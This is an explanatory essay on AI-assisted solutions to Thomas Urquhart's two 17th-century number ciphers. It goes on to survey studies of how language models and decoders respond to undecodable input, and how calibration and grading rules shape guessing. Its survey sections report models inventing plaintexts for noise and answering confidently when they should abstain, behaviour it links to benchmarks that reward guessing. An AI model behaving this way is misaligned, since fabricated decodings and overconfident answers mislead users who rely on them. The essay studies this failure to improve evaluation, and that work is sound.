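Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist and translator of Rabelais, left two ciphers made of numbers. ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017) still listed both as unsolved. The shorter one, the Cyphral Distich, comes at the end of his book *Logopandecteision* (1653). It has two lines of 32 numbers and begins 5.3.27.38.32.

In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model to find and solve an unsolved historical cipher. Jaff, who works at the AI testing company Vals AI, told it to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers and the very hardest ones, such as K4. The model chose the Distich and solved it in 44 minutes. People solved many other old ciphers with AI in 2026, and codebreakers described this to The Straits Times as a turning point.

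The cipher follows 32 appeals to the public, which Urquhart calls Proquiritations, and the accompanying verse promises that an honest reader will find in it "his own heart's wishes". Many of the appeals end with a wish or a desire. The model connected the 32 appeals with the 32 numbers in each line and arrived at this rule:

1. Take the i-th number in a line.
2. Go to the i-th appeal and count that many words into it.
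3. Write down the first letter of the word.

The fifth word of the first appeal begins with O, the third word of the second with G, and the 27th word of the third with O. The first two lines come out as "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND / MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF ..."

Counting the numbers had failed because they do not match letters consistently. In the first line alone, the number 5 stands for O, N and S, and the letter O appears as 5, 27 and 8.

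Anyone with the book can apply the rule, which is the same for both lines. It has no adjustable key, so every letter after the first few tests the rule on new material. Each line has 32 letters and ends with a complete word, the two lines rhyme, and the sentiment fits a royalist in 1653.

Jaff mentions one free choice. The count works at one position only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" is treated as a single word. A solver who may shift any one of the 64 positions by a word in either direction has 129 texts to choose from, or about seven bits. If the model also tried a million rules, that adds 20 bits. The 64 letters supply about 205 bits, so the solution passes easily.

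The numbers contain a small further clue. In four places both lines need the same letter from the same appeal, and each time the second line has the larger number (for instance, 3 and then 33). That would make sense if Urquhart chose an early suitable word for the first line and looked further down for the second. Four cases are not many, but the solution did not depend on this pattern.

The dispute that followed was about the book. Jaff's model had worked from an 1834 edition. A commenter at Schneier on Security (2026) quoted an unsourced claim from Wikipedia that the British Library's 1653 copy has no cipher after the last appeal. This turned out to be true of that copy, but kjfriedo, a reader writing on the Czech site Root.cz, reports in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém* that a copy in the National Library of Scotland has the complete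 Distich. A New Zealand library describes the final group of leaves in its copy as typeset differently. The printer therefore probably issued the book in more than one form, and nobody has yet established which came first.

If no copy from 1653 had contained the cipher, a later editor might have invented it. In that case the solution would still be correct, since the numbers would still spell a prayer for the king, but the prayer would not be Urquhart's. The four tests can't detect this misattribution because they show only that somebody put the message in. Historians need the physical books to find out who did.

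### The Octastich and its nine unreadable letters

Urquhart's other cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, has 285 numbers and belongs to *The Jewel* (1652). The model found almost the same rule for it, but with pages instead of appeals, so the k-th number counts words on page k. This rule produces an eight-line royalist prayer that begins GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE and ends with AMEN, SO BE IT.

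This solution needs more exceptions than the first. From position 159 onward, each number refers to the page before the expected one. The model suggested that Urquhart had used one page twice or that the printer had repeated a number. The book's length gives some independent support for the shift, because the book has 284 numbered pages and the last number would otherwise refer to a page that doesn't exist.

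In the digital transcription the model used, 231 of the 275 readable positions pointed exactly to the first word on the page with the right initial. The other 44 were off by one to three words, which the model attributed to hyphenated words, ampersands and similar counting problems. Even if a solver could make such adjustments at will, specifying 44 of them would take under 300 bits, while the 275 letters supply about 880.

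Nine letters in the fifth line did not make sense. The line starts with AND and finishes with THIS USURP'D AUTHORITIE, but the numbers in between decode to CONERTHTO. The model reported that it had tried shifting the page, dropping letters and assuming misprints without producing English, and that either Urquhart or the printer had probably made a mistake. It left a gap there in its transcription.

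Kjfriedo later checked this passage against scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and got the same nine letters, so a transcription error doesn't explain the shift. The page numbers in that copy are continuous, so a missing or duplicated page can't explain it either. The next letters do spell THIS, although the H depends on how one counts a word split across two lines. By 10 September nobody had checked all 285 positions in a physical copy. On 7 November Oranchak, who had worked on the Zodiac cipher, commented that both of Urquhart's ciphers appeared to be correctly solved.

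Eight of the nine odd letters come from the first word on the page with that initial, just as in the readable parts. This suggests that Urquhart looked those letters up on purpose and that the problem is in what he was trying to spell. An anonymous commenter proposed that "Conerth" was a variant spelling of Cornerth, the surname of a prominent family at the time. This reading counts in its own favour by keeping every letter, but it leaves "and Conerth to this usurp'd authoritie" without an obvious verb. Rare surnames in variant spellings can also match many seven-letter strings. Unless someone finds a reason to expect that family in the poem, the verdict on these nine letters is undetermined.

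## What language models do when there is nothing to decode

Claude Fable 5.1 left a gap where it could not turn nine letters of Urquhart's second cipher into English. The rest of the poem was readable, so the model could see what a correct reading looked like. A model has no such example when its whole input is unreadable. A few studies suggest what models do in that case, though most of them tested models that are now old.

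### Random bytes under seven ciphers

The files in the ACTS benchmark come closest to having nothing to decode. In *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, Ibrahim and Salama (2026) encrypted random bytes and asked models to name the cipher. Decrypting a file with the key would yield only random bytes, so no file held a message.

The main set has 127 files, about 18 for each of seven ciphers: AES-128, AES-256, DES, 3DES, ChaCha20, RSA and ML-KEM (a new method meant to withstand quantum computers). The three models, which anyone can download, were Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron Super. Ibrahim and Salama also tested an agent that could run analysis programs on the files, and a conventional classifier that they trained on measurements such as file length and byte frequencies.

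| System | What it received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | Contents and filename | 71.7% |
| Three models | Contents only | 30.8% |
| Agent with analysis programs | Contents and filename | 92.9% |
| Agent with analysis programs | Contents only | 41.3% |
| Trained classifier | Measurements of the contents | 69.2% |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 14.3% |

The filenames contain the answer, as in AES-256-CBC_1kb.bin, so the first row mostly measures whether a model can read a label. The paper also gives a score of 100% for the filename alone, but that score comes from a program that searches the filename for the name of a cipher. The models were not tested on filenames alone, so the comparison cannot show that adding ciphertext disrupts their reading of the name, as the paper infers.

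Without the filename, the best clue is the length of the file. AES output comes in blocks of 16 bytes and DES output in blocks of 8, while an ML-KEM ciphertext of this type is always 1,088 bytes long. Length does not separate AES-128 from AES-256, or DES from 3DES, and without the key nothing else should either. Someone who identified the other three ciphers perfectly, always knew which pair a file belonged to, and guessed within the pair would average five in seven, or 71%. The classifier's 69.2% is therefore close to the most anyone could expect. (It comes from a larger set of 7,000 files, and the classifier had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison with the models.)

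The models apparently failed to use even file length. They hardly ever identified ML-KEM, although all its files are the same length. They received the bytes as text and had at most 512 tokens to answer, which left little room for counting. A fixed rule based only on file length scored 46.4% on the same 127 files.

Ibrahim and Salama conclude that larger models are better at reading labels and confabulate more confidently, but are not much better at analysing ciphertext. They base this mainly on two models from different companies. GPT-OSS beat the smaller Gemma 4 by 35 percentage points when the models saw filenames and by six when they did not. Ibrahim and Salama left out the leading closed models to save money, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

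The paper does not mention a "cannot tell" option. Its accuracy score counts only correct names, so a model that declined to answer would score zero on a file, while one that guessed at random would be right one time in seven. If a file could equally well be AES-128 or AES-256, the best possible answer is "one of these two, and I can't tell which", but that answer would receive no credit.

One of the paper's main findings is that forcing a model to reason step by step doesn't improve its accuracy. Ibrahim and Salama tested this by replacing the models with the length rule, which they based on answers from a pilot. The rule scored 46.4% under all three reasoning formats. Because it looks only at a file's length, it gives the same answer however much reasoning surrounds it, so the finding doesn't tell us whether reasoning would help a model. In their conclusion, Ibrahim and Salama describe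 the result on the 127 files as a direct observation of live models, but they say in their description of the method that no live models ran.

### Asking for the plaintext of AES

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) asked models to recover the message, whereas ACTS required only the name of the cipher. They encrypted 501 English texts in nine ways, from Caesar shifts to AES, and gave the ciphertexts to seven models. Six of the models date from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the seventh, o4-mini, dates from 2025.

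They scored each output by how closely its letters matched the original:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Identical texts score 1, but unrelated texts score above 0, because any two passages share some letters in the same order. To measure this baseline, Maskey and colleagues scored "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin designers use to fill a page, and it averaged about 0.18.

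The models scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on AES with a random 128-bit key, and between 0.19 and 0.22 when the prompt included a worked example for each cipher. Their output therefore resembled the true plaintext about as much as dummy Latin did.

Some of the models probably invented decodings, but the scores don't separate inventions from refusals. If a model wrote "this cannot be decrypted without the key" as its answer, the formula would compare that sentence with the plaintext like any other text. A blank answer would score 0, so the averages are too high for most answers to have been blank.

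The prompt also encouraged the model to invent an answer. It described the model as an expert in cryptanalysis and instructed it to give the "most reasonable partial result" if full decryption was impossible. AES ciphertext yields no partial result without the key, so a model that followed the instruction had to make something up.

The RSA texts were readable, although they look equally hopeless and the paper puts them in the same "hard" category. RSA's security depends on a number too large to factor, but here that number was only 3,233, which is 53 × 61. The program also encrypted each character separately, so a given letter always became the same number. The worked example in the longer prompt supplied many of these values. They are enough to decode the opening of one of the dataset's legal texts, 2159 2170 1313 1992 281 2185 2160 2412, as "The cour".

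It would have been correct to call the AES texts noise but wrong to call the RSA texts noise, even though the similarity scores for the two hardly differ. With the worked examples, no model scored above 0.24 on RSA, and the best three recovered about 1% of the texts exactly.

### Filling in what sounds right

Models can also invent part of a message they have otherwise decoded. One example from Maskey and colleagues is a Caesar-shifted sentence about how the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9 has revolutionized genetic engineering. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned "the construction of blue box9 has revolutionized genetic engineering". No Caesar shift turns the enciphered "CRISPR-Cas" into "blue box", but the paper lists this output as a sign of good comprehension, with a score of 0.70.

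Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) found this often enough in *CipherBank* to call it shortcut reasoning. A model decodes some of the text and works out the rest from the meaning, sometimes substituting a synonym for the right word. To test how much the models depended on meaning, the team added noise to the 40 most predictable plaintexts before encrypting them with the same ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%.

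CipherBank tests models from 2024 and the very beginning of 2025 on 2,358 problems, all of which have a solution, so it doesn't measure what a model does with noise. It does show how a model can produce a fluent sentence after only partly carrying out the decoding. Chat models in particular tended to add, drop or rearrange words, which Li and colleagues attribute to a preference for fluency over exactness.

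A model is sometimes right to fill in gaps from context. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and Zajac, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on photographs of old postcards written in cipher. On one card, the sender had replaced each letter with a number. The model misread a few of the handwritten numbers, then corrected most of these errors while deciphering, probably because the surrounding words showed what belonged there. Human codebreakers do the same with a smudged letter, and it works when most of the message has already been reliably deciphered.

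GPT-5.2 behaved differently from one card to the next. One card was in pigpen, a cipher that replaces letters with pieces of a grid. After transcribing it, the model asked whether the sender had used the standard alphabet and whether the user knew any of the words, which was a sensible alternative to guessing when the text was undetermined. When Antal and colleagues told it to search for the key instead, it gave a wrong reading. On another card, with stretched lettering, it presented a partly wrong transcription with very high confidence. The researchers also warn that the model often mistakes ornate handwriting for cipher symbols. Their case study covered only a handful of cards and gives no error rates.

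### Guessing English

A clearer case of invention comes from *RASHID* (2026), in which Bafna, Shim and colleagues studied how well a model can learn an unfamiliar language from materials in its prompt. They scrambled the alphabets of real languages, as in a simple substitution cipher, to make languages that no model could have seen. The French for "this is an example sentence" became "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ".

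The experiment would fail if a model could undo the scrambling. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, 150 texts based on Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They told it to guess the language, then the method, then decipher the text and translate it into English.

For four of the five languages, the model consistently guessed English, even when the text was in an Indian script. In those cases it explained that somebody had mapped English letters or words onto the script. For the fifth language, Polish, it often guessed correctly. Its decipherments had almost nothing in common with the originals. When Bafna and colleagues left out the word lists that otherwise came with each text, the results were "entirely random and unrelated to the source text".

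These texts did contain messages, and they were paragraphs, far longer than the unicity distance of a simple substitution, so a good enough codebreaker should have been able to read many of them. GPT-5.1 could honestly have answered that it couldn't recover the message, but it would have been wrong to answer that there was none. Bafna and colleagues don't report whether it ever gave either answer.

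The paper calls the ciphers secure only "in the context of our prompting setup", which presented the text as a new language and set out the steps to follow. In 2026 people used newer models to solve much harder historical ciphers, often by letting the model write and run programs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a model writes after failing than about which ciphers models can break today.

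None of these studies gave a language model plain noise, asked whether it contained a message, and scored the answer. None of them tested the strongest models of late 2026 either, so they don't show how often a current model would correctly say that noise contains no message. Researchers who work on speech and brain recordings have run this kind of control on their own decoders.

### Speech recognition without speech

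Whisper is OpenAI's model for turning speech into text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran its large-v3 version, from 2023, on about 301,000 recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript was almost always blank. Most of the recordings came from public sound collections, after the researchers had removed anything labelled as containing a voice or music. They added about 9,300 files of silence and artificial noise.

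Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the files. Many of the transcripts were the same. "Thank you" made up about 25% of them and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Rarer ones included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a volunteer subtitling project. Barański and colleagues put this down to Whisper's training on video transcripts, in which such phrases are common. (A few of the outputs are less wrong than the label "hallucination" suggests. "Meow" accounts for about 0.5% of them, and some of the recordings were of animals.)

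The words Whisper produced evidently depended on more than the sound, so mishearing a door slam as "thank you" would not fully explain them. Researchers cut or joined 200 of the sounds to make clips of different lengths. Whisper produced words for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. When it did produce words, they matched its transcript of the original recording less than a third of the time.

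The most effective single remedy they tried was a separate program that detected speech and passed only those parts of the audio to Whisper. In their last experiment, they mixed speech with other sounds and measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words actually spoken. Extra words can push it above 100%, and for Whisper alone it was 105% when the sounds came before or after the speech. The speech detector reduced it to 8%, deleting repeated text and known stock phrases from the transcripts reduced it to 17%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%. Neither remedy changes Whisper itself, though other researchers have retrained it.

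### Brain recordings and random numbers

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained models to take EEG recordings of people reading and produce the sentences they read. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked how well such a model would do without EEG data.

They trained each model twice, once on real recordings and once on random numbers paired with the same sentences. The recordings came from ZuCo, a public dataset of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Each model used one of three language models from around 2019 (BART, Pegasus or T5) to write the text. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the true sentence:

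| Language model | Real recordings | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| BART, given the correct earlier words | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Pegasus, given the correct earlier words | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| T5, given the correct earlier words | 43.5 | 43.6 |

The last three rows use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the true sentence up to each point and predicts only the next word. Developers often train models this way, but Jo and colleagues found that earlier EEG studies had also tested them this way, which at least tripled most of the scores in their comparison. A patient using an EEG decoder could not supply the correct words, because the decoder is supposed to find them.

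With or without this help, the models did about as well on random numbers as on brain activity. T5 did about one point better with real recordings, but the gap was only half a point on a second selection of the data. When one volunteer had read a lukewarm sentence about a film, the BART model trained and tested on recordings produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The one trained and tested on random numbers produced a sentence about a man's education at the University of Virginia.

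A model trained on noise from the start shows what score the language model can reach from its knowledge of typical sentences alone. A decoder has to beat that score to show that it is reading the signal. Training a model on recordings and then testing it on noise would have been a weaker control, because a drop in its score might mean only that the noise differed from its training data.

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply so far, accepting this result but attributing it to the data. They repeated the comparison on ZuCo with eight models and again could not distinguish real recordings from noise. They argue that EEG signals drift so much from hour to hour and day to day that a model needs several recordings of the same sentence. So they recorded volunteers reading sentences and then silently recalling them, with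 each sentence repeated 4 or 16 times over several days.

On this new dataset, real recordings scored between 9 and 17 and noise between 1 and 7. Unlike the earlier score, which measured text, this one is the correlation, as a percentage, between numbers that a model computes from the recording and numbers that represent the meaning of the sentence. A correlation of 17% is weak, and no model had to write a sentence. The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but the sentences recurred across sessions, so the test sentences could have appeared in training.

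The control also has a problem: for all eight models, the noise scores on the new dataset and on ZuCo match to two decimal places. The two datasets contain different sentences, so separate runs should rarely match this closely. Zhang and colleagues may have reused the ZuCo scores. If so, the new recordings have no noise control of their own, which weakens the claim that they contain readable language.

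### Why noise turns into ordinary sentences

Whisper and the EEG models learned from pairs of inputs and texts. Ideally, such a decoder estimates how probable each text is given the input. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | input) ∝ p(input | text) × p(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a text, and the second measures how common that text is to begin with. If the input is equally likely under every text, the first factor is constant and drops out. This leaves p(text), the probability the decoder gave each text before it received any input. For example, video transcripts often end with thanks, and Wikipedia has many biographies containing the phrase "he was".

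A codebreaker with a one-time-pad ciphertext can reasonably expect some messages more than others, but it is an error to pick the most probable message and present it as the one that was sent. A decoder that always prints its best guess makes this error every time the input is uninformative.

Real decoders only approximate this. Whisper's output changed with clip length, which should not matter when a clip contains no speech. But the basic account probably applies to chat models too. GPT-5.1's guesses of English look like those of a model that had learned mostly from English text and could get little information from the cipher.

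The comparison fails in several ways. Whisper's inventions are repetitive enough for a list of phrases to catch many of them, but what a chat model invents depends on the whole conversation. A user who mentions a wartime spy may well get a spy's message, and one who mentions a love letter may get endearments, so no list of stock phrases would catch both.

The EEG models also had no way to reject an input. Every input in their training was paired with a sentence, so they always produced one. A chat model can reply that it found nothing, or request more information, as GPT-5.2 did with the pigpen card. If it can run programs, it can also test a proposed key on the ciphertext, whereas nobody can test a sentence decoded from EEG by turning it back into the same brain activity.

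Finally, noisy output means something different in the two cases. If an EEG decoder does no better than one trained on random numbers, the recordings may not contain the words. The RSA texts did contain words that a patient person could decode by hand, yet the models' answers were only slightly closer to them than dummy Latin was.

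## Measuring whether a model's verdicts can be trusted

A model that gives a noise verdict can also state how sure it is. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of 100 noise verdicts should be right about 90 times.

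Chat models may not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how far a set of stated probabilities was from the truth. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for five inputs, and the reader in question has a computer but no keys:

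| Input | Stated probability of no recoverable message | Truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0.9 | None | 0.01 |
| One-time-pad ciphertext | 0.8 | None | 0.04 |
| Random letters | 0.6 | None | 0.16 |
| Caesar cipher, 100 letters | 0.1 | Recoverable | 0.01 |
| Simple substitution, 200 letters | 0.7 | Recoverable | 0.49 |

The true value is 1 if the input has no recoverable message and 0 if it has one. The last column is the squared difference between the true value and the stated probability. The Brier score is the average of that column, 0.142, and lower is better. Most of it comes from the last row, where the model mistook a message for noise. A model that gave every input a 0.5 probability of being noise would score 0.25, and one that gave every input a probability of 1 would score 0.40.

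A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The tester groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

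A low ECE doesn't make the verdicts useful. If 60% of the inputs are noise, a model that ignores the input and always assigns a 60% probability of noise has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than always assigning 50%.

A model can also be calibrated on one collection of inputs and badly miscalibrated on another. Suppose half the inputs in a test are noise, and those the model labels noise with 90% confidence are noise 90% of the time. Such a verdict multiplies the odds of noise by nine. Among cipher passages in diplomatic letters, perhaps one in a hundred is noise, so the same verdict would raise the odds only from 1:99 to 9:99 and be right about 8% of the time, unless the model took account of where the text came from.

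Another way to use confidence is to let the model answer only when it is fairly sure. A tester can rank the verdicts from most to least confident and plot the error rate against the share of inputs answered. For example, a model might be wrong on 2 of its 50 surest verdicts (4%), 8 of its 80 surest (10%), and 20 of all 100 (20%). If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be roughly flat at 20%.

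This curve depends only on the order of the verdicts, so a systematically overconfident model can still have a good curve. The curve can also hide which inputs the model avoids. If the 50 surest verdicts all concern Caesar ciphers, for example, the 4% doesn't measure performance on noise.

### Why accuracy misleads

If one input in a hundred holds a message, a model that always answers "noise" is 99% accurate. On a test like CipherBank, every item has a solution, so never answering "noise" doesn't lower a model's score.

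Measuring two error rates separately shows how both models fail. One is the share of readable inputs that a model calls noise, and the other is the share of noise inputs for which it invents a decoding. The first model calls 100% of readable inputs noise and invents decodings for 0% of noise inputs, and the second model can have the reverse rates.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

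Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading language models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none. The model should therefore guess however small p is.

A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer with errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can end up favouring models that guess, even if nobody intends it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered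 almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

How much this matters for decoding depends on how the tester scores the answer. Exact-match grading offers very little reward for a blind guess at a whole plaintext, because the guess is almost never exactly right. Partial credit offers more. Under Maskey and colleagues' similarity score, even dummy Latin beat a blank answer. A blind guess is also more likely to earn credit when there is a short list of options, such as the seven ciphers in ACTS.

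The 2025 paper also applies its theory directly to ciphers. Imagine training text in which the question "What is the decryption of h?" always comes with the right plaintext. A model that can't break the cipher will then give wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

1 − β − 2 / (|M| − 1) − δ

Here |M| is the number of possible messages. β measures how much better than chance the model can tell right plaintexts from wrong ones, and is close to zero for a secure cipher. δ measures one way the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. If there are a million possible messages and δ is zero, the model is wrong practically every time, because it has learned that such questions get answers but can't work out what they are.

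A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model's δ is 1, meaning it no longer imitates the training text. Calibration in this sense concerns how closely a model's output matches its training data, so a model can be poorly calibrated and still state its confidence in its verdicts accurately.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

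For t = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from giving it. At 60% this comes to −0.6, so the model should abstain, and at 90% it comes to +0.6, so it should answer. The break-even point is exactly 75%. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The 2026 paper uses 3.)

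When this rule is applied to decoding, the verdict that counts as "I don't know" is "undetermined". A noise verdict is a claim about the input, and it can be false. If the tester treats it as an abstention, a model can call every ciphertext noise without being penalized for the false verdicts.

The right penalty for a wrong reading is hard to set because the harm varies. Misreading a newspaper puzzle does no harm, but a wrong reading that names a murderer could do a great deal. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the use and that nobody can set it for every question. They argue that the exact penalty matters less if testers tell the model what it is, because a good model can then answer more often when the penalty is low and less often when it is high. If testers keep the penalty secret, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher will depend on the penalty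 they chose.

But this tests a model only when it is given the stakes, and people who paste a string into a chatbot rarely mention any. A model could follow the stated rule perfectly on a test and still guess when no rule is given.

Penalties for errors also make abstaining look good. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how errors would count. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a sign of overconfidence, which seems right, since a model that accurately estimated its chances of being right would abstain when answering had a negative expected score. Still, these scores are hard to interpret without also knowing how many questions each model got right.

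The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With the penalties stated, it improved every model's score. This supports the claim about incentives, but nobody retrained a model, so we don't know how much guessing would decline if the main benchmarks changed their grading.

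OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations will not disappear just because models learn more. Accuracy will never reach 100%, according to the paper, because some questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or search tools. For example, no model can recover the message from a properly used one-time pad without the key. The paper also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

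Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. For instance, the solution to Urquhart's Octastich was an almost complete poem with an acknowledged gap of nine letters. A strict grader might not mark it right, but it is neither wrong nor an abstention.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested how often models abstain when they should. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The questions fall into six overlapping groups:

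- The answer is unknown to anyone.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background lacks a necessary fact.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The datasets also include answerable questions so the researchers could detect models that abstain too much. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that always abstains has perfect recall, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. Because precision was generally high, they concentrated on recall.

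In tests of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, recall was nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions and close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. On some datasets, models that answered more questions correctly also abstained better, while on others they abstained worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Surprisingly, abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, and it was lower even on mathematics and science, where reasoning had improved their accuracy. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

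The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states contain information about whether a problem is solvable, but that the models fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are responsible. They compared versions of another set of models, Tülu 3, saved after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. But the main comparison covers only two small open models, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. An instruction that described when to abstain also helped both reasoning and ordinary models. The reasoning models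 of late 2026 may not have the same weakness to the same degree.

The grading is another source of uncertainty. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The researchers checked this on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Their definition of abstention also includes answers with caveats. Under that definition, a model that invented a decoding of a cipher and added "this is only a guess" might count as having abstained.

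### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

More recent figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate:

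wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

It is the number of questions the model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

In autumn 2026, this rate varied widely among leading models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which omits questions that had become too easy, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

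Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 guessed far more often. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is a guessing rate of roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right.

A high guessing rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. Fable 5.1 gave about three right answers for every wrong one, and it had the highest accuracy on the board. The rate leaves right answers out, so a model that got 99 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%. Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on the cost of an error. The figures for Carbon's right and wrong answers below are worked out from its net score and guessing rate, and all figures are rounded:

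| | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 leads only if errors are free. (The last column is a little unfair to both, because nobody told them that an error would cost 3 points, and they might have abstained more if they had known.)

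A low rate doesn't prove ability either. The lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth of 36 in their original ranking by net score. They add that this is rare in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

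These rates also aren't comparable with other figures of the same name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day as the company revised its announcement.

### From unknown facts to undecodable strings

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that abstains is reporting a gap in its own knowledge. A model that labels an input as noise makes a stronger claim, that the stated reader could not find an answer in it. A model could be very good at judging what it knows and bad at judging whether an input is noise.

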